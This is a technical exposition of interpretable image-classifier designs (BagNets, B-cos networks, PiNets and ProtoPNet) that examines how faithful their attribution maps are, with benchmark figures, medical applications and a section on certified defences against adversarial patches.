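According to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), BagNet-33 has one 3-by-3 convolution near the input and one in the first block of each of its four stages. The first three stages have a stride of 2. The receptive field of one unit at the top, calculated backward through these layers, is 3, 7, 15, 31 and finally 33 pixels wide. Without the 3-by-3 kernel in the last stage, the field is 17 pixels wide, and without those in the last two stages it is 9. Brendel and Bethge tested these three sizes, 33, 17 and 9 pixels.

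The strides multiply to 8, so neighbouring units are 8 pixels apart, compared with 32 in ResNet-50. On a 224-pixel picture, BagNet-33 has (224 − 33)/8 + 1 positions along each side, which rounds down to 24 and gives 576 positions in total.

### The logit as an average of patch scores

Let xₚ be the patch of pixels under position p, and fₖ(xₚ) the value of channel k there. As in ResNet-50, averaging over the n positions and weighting the channels can change places, so the logit is a sum over positions:

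logit = (1/n) · Σₚ e(xₚ), with e(xₚ) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(xₚ)

The value e(xₚ) is the patch's score for the class, and any constant term can go into e.

The array of scores is a class activation map, but e(xₚ) depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge contrast this with an ordinary class activation map, whose features come from the whole image, leaving the map's relation to the pixels unclear. The function e is also the same at every position, so the same patch, such as one showing a cat's ear, gets the same score anywhere in any picture.

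With patches two pixels wide, the four-pixel example has almost this structure. It adds the patch scores instead of averaging them and applies a different function to each patch, but neither difference affects the argument. The scores are a = 1 and b = 1, which sum to the output of 2. The saturated left patch gets its full score of 1 because the map contains the value of a itself, which is computed without a gradient, mask or baseline.

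### What the sum leaves open

The patch scores don't determine how to divide the credit among the pixels inside a patch. In the right patch of the four-pixel example, (2, −1) and (1, 0) both add up to 1. A finer map requires applying a post-hoc method to e and making the choices that method involves. But the possible error is smaller than usual, because methods that follow the network's connections can't move the credit for a patch outside its 33 by 33 pixels.

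The patches also overlap. Neighbouring patches in BagNet-33 share 25 of their 33 columns, and a pixel that is not near the image border lies in 16 to 25 patches, four or five along each axis. A heatmap usually shows each patch's score on a tile of 8 by 8 pixels, so a bright tile means there is evidence somewhere in the surrounding patch, whose area is 17 times as large.

For the same reason, a patch's share is not how much the logit would fall if someone covered the patch. Covering 33 by 33 pixels can change the scores at 9 positions along each axis, or 81 of the 576. The covered patch's own score becomes that of a plain grey patch, which may be positive or negative rather than zero.

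Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to benchmark attribution methods, since the true attributions are directly available. This is a good use for them, but those attributions are scores for overlapping patches. A benchmark for individual pixels would still need a rule for dividing each patch's score among its pixels.

### Accuracy, speed and the patches that count

With patches of 17 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet, about the level of AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 87.6%. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) reported a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% for BagNet-17, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. On a subset of ten easily distinguished classes, the accuracies were much closer, at 95.9% and 99.6%.

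BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50. In batches of 64 images, they processed about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge attribute this to the reduced downsampling, which leaves the upper layers with hundreds of positions to compute instead of 49. The size of the slowdown seems to depend on the set-up, because Xiang and colleagues measured nearly equal times per image, 12.1 milliseconds for BagNet-17 and 11.8 for ResNet-50.

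Because each score depends on its patch alone, Brendel and Bethge could search the whole validation set for the patches with the most evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. A localization score based on the fish's outline would count this as an error. When the network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, the highest-scoring patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber. With a ResNet-50, a heatmap over the fingers couldn't show that the fingers alone were the evidence, because the units there might also have depended on the fish.

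Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy stayed within three or four percentage points of the original. Much of the decision therefore seems to depend on how many patches favour the class rather than on the exact size of their scores.

### Testing BagNet maps on other networks

Brendel and Bethge also used the BagNet maps to test whether other networks rely on the same parts of a picture. They ranked 8-by-8-pixel squares by attribution, masked the top 100 (about 13% of the picture), and recorded the average probability that the tested network still assigned to the leading class. A lower probability means the masked squares mattered more. They computed the post-hoc maps on the network under test, but the BagNet maps without access to it.

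| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

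On VGG-16, DeepLIFT did better than BagNet-33 and almost as well as the other two BagNets. On the three deeper networks, every BagNet map beat every post-hoc map by a clear margin.

The experiment supports Brendel and Bethge's conclusion that the networks rely on similar parts of the picture, but it doesn't show that BagNet maps explain ResNet-50. The maps show where a different network found evidence, and covering a cat's face will make any competent classifier perform worse. If ResNet-50 relied on the litter box and the BagNet didn't, the BagNet's map would leave the litter box out. The experiment also doesn't test whether the maps are faithful to the BagNet, because their faithfulness follows from the architecture.

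The result does count against the post-hoc maps. The best 100 squares would do at least as well as any other 100, so a map that does much worse than one from another network must be far from ranking the squares by their joint effect.

Some of the gap may come from the size of the squares, though. BagNet scores are 8 pixels apart, the same as the width of the masked squares, and each score already combines the evidence from a whole patch. The post-hoc maps have a noisy score for every pixel, and the 64 scores in a square may be too few for the noise to cancel. Rao and colleagues found that integrated gradients localized much better after a blur with a kernel of 65 pixels or more. Blurring the post-hoc maps to the width of a BagNet patch would have made the comparison fairer, as would including Grad-CAM, which also makes coarse maps.

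*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) tests each map on the network it came from. It deletes one patch at a time, records the drop in the logit and compares these drops with the map. It matches the training pictures to the test pictures so that the deletions are not unfamiliar to the network. Across 23 attribution methods, networks designed to be explainable had significantly more accurate maps than standard ones. This is better evidence for such designs than a comparison across networks, although the test again measures accuracy against the effects of removing patches.

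### No relations between distant parts

A BagNet can't use the arrangement of parts that are further apart than the width of a patch. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture with five unconnected wheels, which would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the network adds up the evidence from the wheels whether or not a frame connects them.

This also means that the effects of distant changes add up. Suppose a user masks several separate squares that are at least q pixels apart, where q is the width of a patch. Then

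f(x) − f(x with all masks) = Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x with mask i) ]

The equation holds because no patch is wide enough to contain pixels from two masks, so each patch score depends on at most one mask. In the four-pixel example, removing either patch lowers the output by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. The effects of removing pixels within the same patch need not add up, as with the two pixels of the saturated left patch.

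Brendel and Bethge used the equation to test ordinary networks. They divided each picture into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its mean colour, which masked a quarter of the picture. They then correlated the effect of applying all the masks at once with the sum of the effects of applying each one alone. In VGG-16, parts of the picture more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

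Correlation is a weak test here. If masking everything at once always had half the combined effect of the separate masks, the correlation would still be perfect. Images with a lot of evidence also tend to show large effects under both joint and separate masking, which raises the correlation whether or not the parts interact. The result suggests that VGG-16 is similar to a BagNet, but it doesn't justify treating VGG-16's logit as a sum over patches.

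Brendel and Bethge also scrambled pictures with an algorithm that roughly preserves local texture but destroys the overall shape. People found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise, but VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of them correctly, compared with 90.1% of the originals.

A BagNet can thus show that a task can be solved with less information than its designers thought. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a task of telling closed contours from open ones, which seems to require following the whole line. BagNet-33 reached nearly 90% accuracy. Its map showed that it often recognised an open contour by the endpoint of a short edge, which fits inside a single patch.

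### A limit on adversarial patches

The small receptive field also gives a guarantee against adversarial patches, which are small areas whose pixels an attacker can set at will, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, it misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

In a BagNet, it is easy to count the scores that such a patch can change. Along one axis, the field of position k starts at pixel k · s and ends at k · s + q − 1, for a receptive field of q pixels and a stride of s. An adversarial patch p pixels wide that starts at pixel a overlaps this field if k · s is between a − q + 1 and a + p − 1. This range contains p + q − 1 whole numbers, so the number of multiples of s in it is at most

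⌈(p + q − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224-pixel picture. For BagNet-17, it can reach (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions along each axis, or 36 of the 676 scores. For BagNet-33, it can reach 8 along each axis, or 64 of 576. For ResNet-50, with a field of 483 pixels and a stride of 32, the formula gives 17, and since the grid has only 7 positions on each side, the patch can reach all 49.

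A patch within a score's receptive field may have little influence on that score. In the attacks on ResNet-50, the share of positions that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, so the patch didn't corrupt every position. This is consistent with influence being concentrated near the centre of the receptive field, but that is only a tendency, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

The limit alone doesn't protect a BagNet, because the attacker can make 36 scores so large that they dominate the average. Xiang and colleagues therefore combine the scores differently. For each class, their method sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6-by-6 window with the highest total, drops that window and adds up the rest. If an attacker inflates the scores for a wrong class, the method drops the inflated window. Xiang and colleagues prove that a wrong class's final total cannot exceed its total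 outside the attacked area. To certify a picture, they compare this maximum with the lowest total the correct class could have, for every possible position of the adversarial patch.

When defended against adversarial patches covering 2% of the pixels, BagNet-17 classified 54.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. For 26.0% of pictures, no such patch could change the correct answer, wherever it was placed. On the ten-class subset, these figures were 95.0% and 86.7%. BagNet-33 classified more of the subset's clean pictures correctly (96.3%), but its guarantee covered slightly fewer (86.0%) because each adversarial patch affects a larger share of its scores.

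*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) obtains robustness guarantees using a similar architecture. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses a BagNet with clipped features to protect object detectors.

### Small lesions in medical images

Recent applications are mostly medical. Early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, causes small, scattered lesions that fit inside a BagNet's patches. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet-33 to detect it in photographs of the retina. They added the sum of the absolute patch scores, times a constant, to the training loss. This keeps most scores close to zero, so the map highlights only a few places.

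The BagNet's accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.4% for a ResNet-50. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold, was 0.904, compared with 0.935. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 photographs. Of the highest-ranked regions in the BagNet's map, 94.1% contained a marked lesion, compared with 65.6% for guided backpropagation on the ResNet-50. Because the maps come from different networks, the difference may be due partly to what the networks learned and partly to the maps themselves. The result also measures localization, so it is weak evidence of how faithful guided backpropagation was to the ResNet-50.

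Six ophthalmologists, including three of the paper's authors, then graded photographs with and without help. Their accuracy was 61% on their own, 76% when they saw the network's prediction, and 79% when they also saw boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The network was right on 75% of these photographs by design, so agreeing with it every time would have produced most of the improvement. The boxes had a clearer effect on speed, reducing the time per photograph from 15.9 seconds with the prediction alone to 11.7 seconds.

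BagNets are less well suited to diseases with larger lesions. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, compared plain BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 networks on two grading tasks. The two were about equally accurate for diabetic retinopathy, at 85.9% and 85.7%, but for age-related macular degeneration BagNet-33 reached 74.5% and ResNet-50 78.2%.

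Adding attention layers, which combine information from different positions, raised the BagNet's accuracy on macular degeneration to 76.8%. The final scores still average to the logit, but each one now depends on more than one patch. The attention operates in windows of 10 by 10 positions, which span at least 9 · 8 + 33 = 105 pixels. A second, coarser branch covers a wider area. The evaluation still used squares 33 pixels wide to match the BagNet's receptive field, although the whole network's receptive field is now larger. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* instead runs a BagNet-33 beside a second network for global context. *This actually looks like that* (2024) compares BagNet patches with learned examples.

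Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, applied the sparse map to ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks. In the ResNet-50, the classifier scores each position before averaging instead of after. This doesn't change the logit, but it makes the map available during training, so the loss can include a penalty on it. With this penalty, accuracy on retinal photographs was 89.5%, compared with 89.9% for the original network. When they removed the highest-ranked squares, the sparse maps generally did best on retinal scans and chest X-rays, while guided backpropagation did best on retinal photographs.

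Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that the large receptive fields make these maps coarse. Such large fields also prevent the penalty from tying a score to its location in the image. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, so a single bright spot on an otherwise empty map may depend on a lesion in another part of the eye.

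## B-cos networks and PiNets: a weight for every pixel

In a BagNet, each score depends on one small patch, so its origin is known, but the network can't relate distant parts of a picture. Other designs keep the wide receptive fields of ordinary networks and still give every pixel its own share of the logit. They compute

logit = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is one value of the picture and wᵢ(x) is its weight for the class. In a linear classifier, the weights are the same for every picture, while here they depend on the picture x. With one row of weights per class, the network's whole output is W(x)x. The products wᵢ(x) · xᵢ add up to the logit, so a map of them is complete for a baseline of zero, with no integration path and no redistribution rule.

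### Exact sums are easy to get

*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) calls such networks dynamic linear and notes that ReLU networks share the property. In a ReLU network without biases, W(x) is the gradient, so the products are gradient times input. They sum exactly to the output, but their maps are noisy in deep networks. Biases add a term that the products leave out, as in the four-pixel example.

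Any function f can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)xᵢ, as long as x₁ isn't zero, by setting w₁(x) = f(x)/x₁ and all other weights to zero. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that a map is informative. Whether the map is informative depends on how the network computes its weights.

Böhle and colleagues' first design, the CoDA network, computes its weights from the input. Each unit multiplies its input by two trained matrices, adds a bias, rescales the result to a length of at most 1, and uses this vector as the weights for the same input. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a CoDA network reached 93.8% accuracy, against 93.6% for a ResNet-56. It ran as fast as a typical ResNet but took much longer to train, and Böhle and colleagues had no results for the full ImageNet dataset.

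### The B-cos unit

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele simplified the unit. The direction of its weights is fixed after training, and only their scale depends on the input:

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector rescaled to length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and B is a number the designer chooses. With B = 1, the unit is linear.

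If x = (3, 4), w = (1, 0) and B = 2, then ŵ · x is 3 and the length of x is 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The unit has effectively applied the weights (0.6, 0), so the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0.

A layer of such units is a matrix whose rows the cosines have rescaled. For a given picture, the matrices of all the layers multiply to a single one:

W(x) = W_L(a_L) · … · W₂(a₂) · W₁(x)

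where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. B-cos networks have no biases inside their layers, so W(x)x is the whole output.

This calculation treats the cosines as constants, although they also depend on the input. The unit's true gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288), and gradient times input gives (2.95, −1.15), which also adds up to 1.8. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, because the gradient doesn't change along the line from zero. Both methods give the second input a negative score, while treating the cosines as constants gives it a score of zero. The second input does lower the output, since changing x to (3, 0) raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

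### How training aligns the weights

A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and reaches that length only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. For x = (3, 4), the weights (0.6, 0.8) give an output of 5, while (1, 0) gives only 1.8. The network can reach its upper limit only if every unit does. Training with the binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, rewards a high logit for the correct class and so pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

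A larger B increases this pressure. At a cosine of 0.6, the unit multiplies its linear output by 0.6 for B = 2 and by 0.36 for B = 3, so the network needs better alignment to reach the same logit. The loss flattens once the logit is high, so Böhle and colleagues also divide the output by a constant, which maintains the pressure for longer.

Alignment makes explanations easier to read because it prevents contributions from cancelling. When the weights match the input's direction, each contribution is xᵢ² divided by the length of x, which is never negative. For the input (3, 4), the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. A linear unit with weights (2, −1) would instead give 6 and −4, which sum to 2. Over many layers, such cancelling terms produce noise. Trained networks are only partly aligned, so some contributions can still cancel.

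On CIFAR-10, localization improved considerably as B rose, while accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

B-cos networks take six values per pixel: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute to the logit, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the killer whale's black skin zero attribution. The implicit baseline is zero in all six channels, which doesn't correspond to any colour because r and 1 − r can't both be zero. The encoding also lets us display the weights themselves in colour, and the resulting pictures often resemble the object. They show only pixels with a positive total contribution, so they omit evidence against the class.

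### Accuracy and localization

The first B-cos networks had no batch normalization and took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) added normalization layers without biases and tested more architectures on ImageNet. They measured localization with the grid pointing game, using grids of nine pictures, on which a uniform map scores 11%.

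| Network | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, B-cos (%) | Localization of IG, ordinary network (%) | Localization of IG, B-cos network (%) | Localization of B-cos map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 21.1 | 59.2 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 26.9 | 57.5 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 27.4 | 57.7 | 91.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 23.0 | 50.9 | 92.1 |

The loss of accuracy is small for these networks. It was larger for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design, which fell by 5 points to 77.5%.

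Integrated gradients scored at least about twice as high on the B-cos networks as on the ordinary ones, so the training changed the networks themselves, not only how they are read. The B-cos map scored higher still on the same networks, but this doesn't prove that it is more faithful. A pixel in another cell of the grid can change the cosines that scale the contributions in the correct cell. Integrated gradients counts that influence, while the B-cos map leaves it out. Some of the attribution that integrated gradients places outside the correct cell may therefore reflect real influence.

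Böhle and colleagues blurred all the maps except Grad-CAM's with a 15-pixel-wide kernel before scoring. Rao and colleagues had found that much wider kernels helped integrated gradients, so a wider blur might have narrowed the gap. Grad-CAM also localized well in these tests, though at a much coarser resolution.

### Evidence at the edge of the picture

Some B-cos networks produced exact maps that were hard to read. In a ResNet-18, the map for every class highlighted the border of the picture. The network had no bias parameters, but it had learned to use the border, which every picture has, as a substitute. The border raised the logits of all classes, and the object's features then lowered the logits of the wrong ones.

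The maps correctly showed that the network added up its evidence for "cat" at the border. It used the cat's ears mostly to rule out other animals. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average map over all classes, the shared border contribution vanished and the object appeared. They preferred to change the training target so that the best logit for a wrong class is zero instead of strongly negative. Training then put less pressure on the network to use the object as evidence against other classes, and the maps highlighted the object directly.

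Ordinary biases can matter just as much. Böhle and colleagues trained small ResNets with biases in their normalization layers. With batch normalization, the biases accounted for most of the difference between a picture's two highest logits, and the map W(x)x would have omitted their contribution.

### Converting a trained network

Training a B-cos network from scratch wastes the effort that went into existing networks, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts them instead. The first step rewrites the network without changing its output. To accept six colour channels, the first layer uses half of each original weight for r, g and b, and minus half for the other three. After normalization subtracts the average colour, the extra channels are the negatives of the first three, so the two halves add up to the original result. The network keeps its ReLUs. Arya and colleagues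 then set B to 2 and all biases to zero, and train the network for 90 more passes through ImageNet to recover its accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy: original / B-cos from scratch / converted (%) | Localization: original / B-cos from scratch / converted (%) | Speed-up over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 / 68.7 / 71.5 | 21.2 / 88.0 / 87.4 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 / 75.9 / 76.5 | 24.8 / 90.4 / 92.4 | 2.0 times |
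| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 / 75.9 / 77.3 | 24.2 / 90.4 / 91.7 | 9.0 times |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 / 73.6 / 76.3 | 20.2 / 92.3 / 91.2 | 5.0 times |

The speed-up is based on the time each approach takes to match the accuracy of the B-cos network trained from scratch, and it excludes the time spent training the original network. Converted networks often look more accurate than the originals, but they have also had twice as much training. When Arya and colleagues gave the ordinary networks the same extra training, ResNet-18 reached 71.0% and ResNet-50 with the older weights reached 76.8%, so the conversion itself makes little difference for these two networks. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the newer ResNet-50 weights, which come from a longer and more elaborate training procedure.

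Arya and colleagues also changed single components of the converted ResNet-18, including the last layer, which in their design scores the class at each position and then averages the scores. The order of these steps doesn't matter in an ordinary network, where the last layer is linear, but a B-cos layer isn't linear. When the averaging came first, accuracy stayed at 71.5% while localization fell from 86.8% to 63.8%. A plausible reason is that only the average of the features then has to align with the class's weights, not the features at any one position. Both versions divide the logit exactly, so this is direct evidence that equally exact and accurate networks can have maps of very different quality.

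The conversion also moves the blind spot to the average colour. It keeps the usual normalization, so a pixel of exactly that colour is zero in all six channels and contributes nothing, whatever its weight. B-cos networks trained from scratch skip this normalization and don't have this problem with any colour.

For CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, the results were more mixed. After conversion with ImageNet pictures, a CLIP ResNet-50 classified ImageNet without training on its labels with 59% accuracy, down from 60%. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 54% to 37%. The maps for the match between a whole picture and a text were diffuse. Arya and colleagues sharpened them by giving more weight to positions whose features matched the text, and the sharpest maps came from the best-matching position alone. The sharpened maps explain the match at selected positions,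 which differs from the score CLIP uses to classify the picture.

### PiNets

B-cos networks multiply the picture by weights in every layer, and the pixel weights appear only when someone combines the layers. A PiNet, short for pointwise-interpretable network, puts the multiplication by the picture at the end. An encoder extracts features from the picture x, and a decoder turns them into a coefficient map π(x) with one value for each input feature. The network then computes

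logit = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

where a is a constant and z holds the features used for the explanation, usually the pixels themselves. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this last multiplication a second look at the data. In a softer variant, the network leaves out z and adds up the coefficients alone.

Lobet and Chiaromonte compared PiNets with Grad-CAM on synthetic grey pictures of squares, circles and triangles, where the task was to detect whether a picture contained a triangle. They trained 30 networks of each kind and scored each map by multiplying the share of the triangles it covered by the share of everything else it left out. With unprocessed maps, even the softer PiNets tended to score higher than Grad-CAM. When each map was turned into black and white at the threshold that gave the best score, Grad-CAM did better than the standard PiNet. PiNets caught up when the training included an extra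 penalty or when ten networks were averaged, and they came close to perfect maps after training on just 25 pictures with the triangles marked.

Choosing the threshold required the true outlines, which people rarely have, so the unprocessed comparison is closer to ordinary use. Both comparisons measure localization, though. They show that PiNets can produce sharp maps of the right shapes, but the ordinary networks explained with Grad-CAM may have used less of each triangle.

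Another variant, with a poorly suited decoder, classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficient maps looked random. Only the sum has to be correct, so the encoder can work out the answer and the decoder can spread it over the pixels in any pattern. The better decoder used transposed convolutions, which restrict the possible patterns because they enlarge a coarse grid by spreading each value over a small neighbourhood.

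Training a network to match a pixel count for every picture also restricts them more than training it on yes-or-no labels does, although a count is still a total over locations. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a softer PiNet on satellite pictures labelled only with the numbers of flooded, non-flooded and unusable pixels. For flooded areas, the overlap between its map and hand-drawn outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.256, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on the outlines. For areas that weren't flooded, the overlaps were about equal, at 0.819 and 0.814.

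### Does the explanation have to come first?

Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that B-cos maps don't satisfy a condition they call immediate precedence, which requires a network to build its prediction directly from the explanation. A B-cos network processes the pixels in its first layer, and W(x) exists only after someone multiplies the layers together.

That is an accurate description, but it matters less than they suggest. Suppose a B-cos network has two layers, with matrices W₁ and W₂ for a given picture x. It computes W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x because matrix multiplication is associative. A second network could first compute W₂W₁ and then multiply it by the picture in its last step. This network would satisfy immediate precedence, yet its logits and maps would be identical to those of the first network for every picture. It's hard to see how one network's map could explain a prediction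 while the other's only rationalizes it.

The same rewriting turns a ReLU network without biases into a PiNet whose coefficients are the gradient. This PiNet would meet the condition and produce the familiar speckled maps. The PiNets with the poor decoder also met the condition.

The condition does remove one ambiguity. The B-cos unit above has two exact sums, (1.8, 0) and (2.95, −1.15), and the user has to choose one. A PiNet adds up one particular set of products, so the user doesn't have to choose. But its designer makes an equivalent choice when choosing the architecture, and two PiNets that compute the same function can give completely different locations for the evidence.

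### Weights that depend on the whole picture

Suppose one pixel on a cat's ear and another on the litter box both have the value 1, and the logit is their product. A PiNet can compute this by using the litter-box pixel as the coefficient of the ear pixel and zero as the coefficient of the litter-box pixel. Its map is then 1 on the ear and 0 on the box. A second PiNet can do the reverse, which gives a map of 0 on the ear and 1 on the box. Both maps sum exactly to the logit, and in both networks setting either pixel to zero takes the logit from 1 to 0. In the first network, setting the litter-box pixel to zero also removes the score on the ear, even though the ear pixel hasn't changed.

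The B-cos unit behaves similarly. Changing the second input from 4 to 0 raised the first input's contribution from 1.8 to 3, although the second input's own contribution was zero before and after. In the first layer, one input can affect another's contribution this way only if both lie under the same small kernel. In higher layers, a kernel covers features from much of the image, and converting a network to B-cos form keeps its wide receptive fields. The weight at one pixel in a B-cos ResNet-50 may therefore depend on any other pixel. In a BagNet, a patch's score depends only on the pixels inside that patch, so painting over the litter box can't change the score of an ear patch that doesn't overlap it.

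Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise the problem, and their extra training penalty is meant to reduce it. The network multiplies the picture by its coefficient map and computes a second map from the result, and training penalises any difference between the two. If the first map has blanked out the litter box, the network has to locate the cat without it when computing the second. They also measured how much accuracy the networks lost on these masked pictures. Averaged networks lost the least, followed by those trained with the penalty, while the networks with the poor decoder lost a great deal. This is encouraging, but multiplying by the map also distorts the cat, and they leave a thorough test of reliance on context to later work.

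The grid pointing game doesn't detect this dependence either, because pixels elsewhere can raise or lower all the scores in a cell without changing the cell's share of the total. To find out whether the ear's score depends on the litter box, a user has to cover the box, run the network again and compare the two maps at the ear.

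## Prototype and concept networks with location maps

B-cos networks and PiNets give every pixel a share of the logit, but a high score on a bird's head doesn't show what the network recognised there. Prototype networks show what was recognised by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

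### Comparing positions with prototypes

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a network such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34 and adds two layers with 1-by-1 kernels. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, these layers produce a 7-by-7 grid, and each position p in the grid holds a vector zₚ with one value per channel. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, so a model trained on 200 bird classes has 2,000.

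The network compares each prototype with all 49 vectors. If d is the Euclidean distance between a prototype and a vector, their similarity is

sim = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where the small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when d is zero. Each prototype thus has a map of 49 similarities. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value in each map, and a class's logit is a weighted sum of these values:

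logit = Σⱼ wⱼ · maxₚ sim(zₚ, prototype j)

In a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the best match for a head prototype of that species had a similarity of 6.499, and the best match for a wing prototype had a similarity of 4.392. The formula gives squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the logit.

Training cycles through three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes on class labels, with the weight from each prototype fixed at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. Extra terms in the loss draw at least one vector in each picture towards a prototype of the correct class and keep the vectors away from prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from the training pictures of its class, so every prototype corresponds to a position in a real picture.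 The last stage adjusts the weights, pushing those between a prototype and other classes towards zero.

On cropped bird pictures, the accuracy of ProtoPNets ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same networks without prototypes. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of the data. The last layer also has no constant term, so the prototypes' contributions add up exactly to the logit. Each contribution comes from one position in the grid, but keeping only the maximum causes a kind of saturation. If a picture shows two woodpeckers whose heads match equally well, removing either match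 leaves the logit unchanged.

### The box on the picture

To display a match, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the picture and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the map's values. They do the same for the training picture that supplied the prototype. The user sees two boxes, for example around two birds' heads, and interprets them as the reason for the network's prediction.

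Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that the boxes are misleading. In most of the networks used for this purpose, the average receptive field at the final grid covers the entire picture. The lowest coverage is about 70%, for VGG-19. The vector that matched a head may therefore depend on the branch under the bird, which lies outside the box. Carmichael and colleagues also point out that swapping the rows and columns of the final grid would destroy the match between grid and picture. This would move the boxes without changing the logits, because a maximum doesn't depend on the order of the positions.

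The rectangle can also mislead when two distant positions have almost the same similarity, because it may enclose both of them and everything in between. Carmichael and colleagues' own network, PixPNet, has a restricted receptive field and displays exactly the pixels that can affect the matched vector. Prototypical Relevance Propagation instead keeps the network and uses a form of LRP to trace the similarity back to the pixels, but the map then depends on the choice of LRP rules.

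The objection is correct that pixels outside the box can affect the match. The size of their effect has to be measured, because influence within a receptive field tends to be concentrated near its centre.

### Altering the picture outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this by changing only the pixels that the explanation leaves out. For each bird picture in the test set, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box, this time around the top 10% of the enlarged map. They then lowered that similarity by changing only the pixels outside the box, using 40 small steps of projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct adversarial pictures.

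If the match depended only on the box, nothing would happen to it. Sacha and colleagues recorded four quantities:

- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by their combined area.
- The activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
- The rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that overtake it.
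- The accuracy change compares the network's accuracy on the original and altered pictures.

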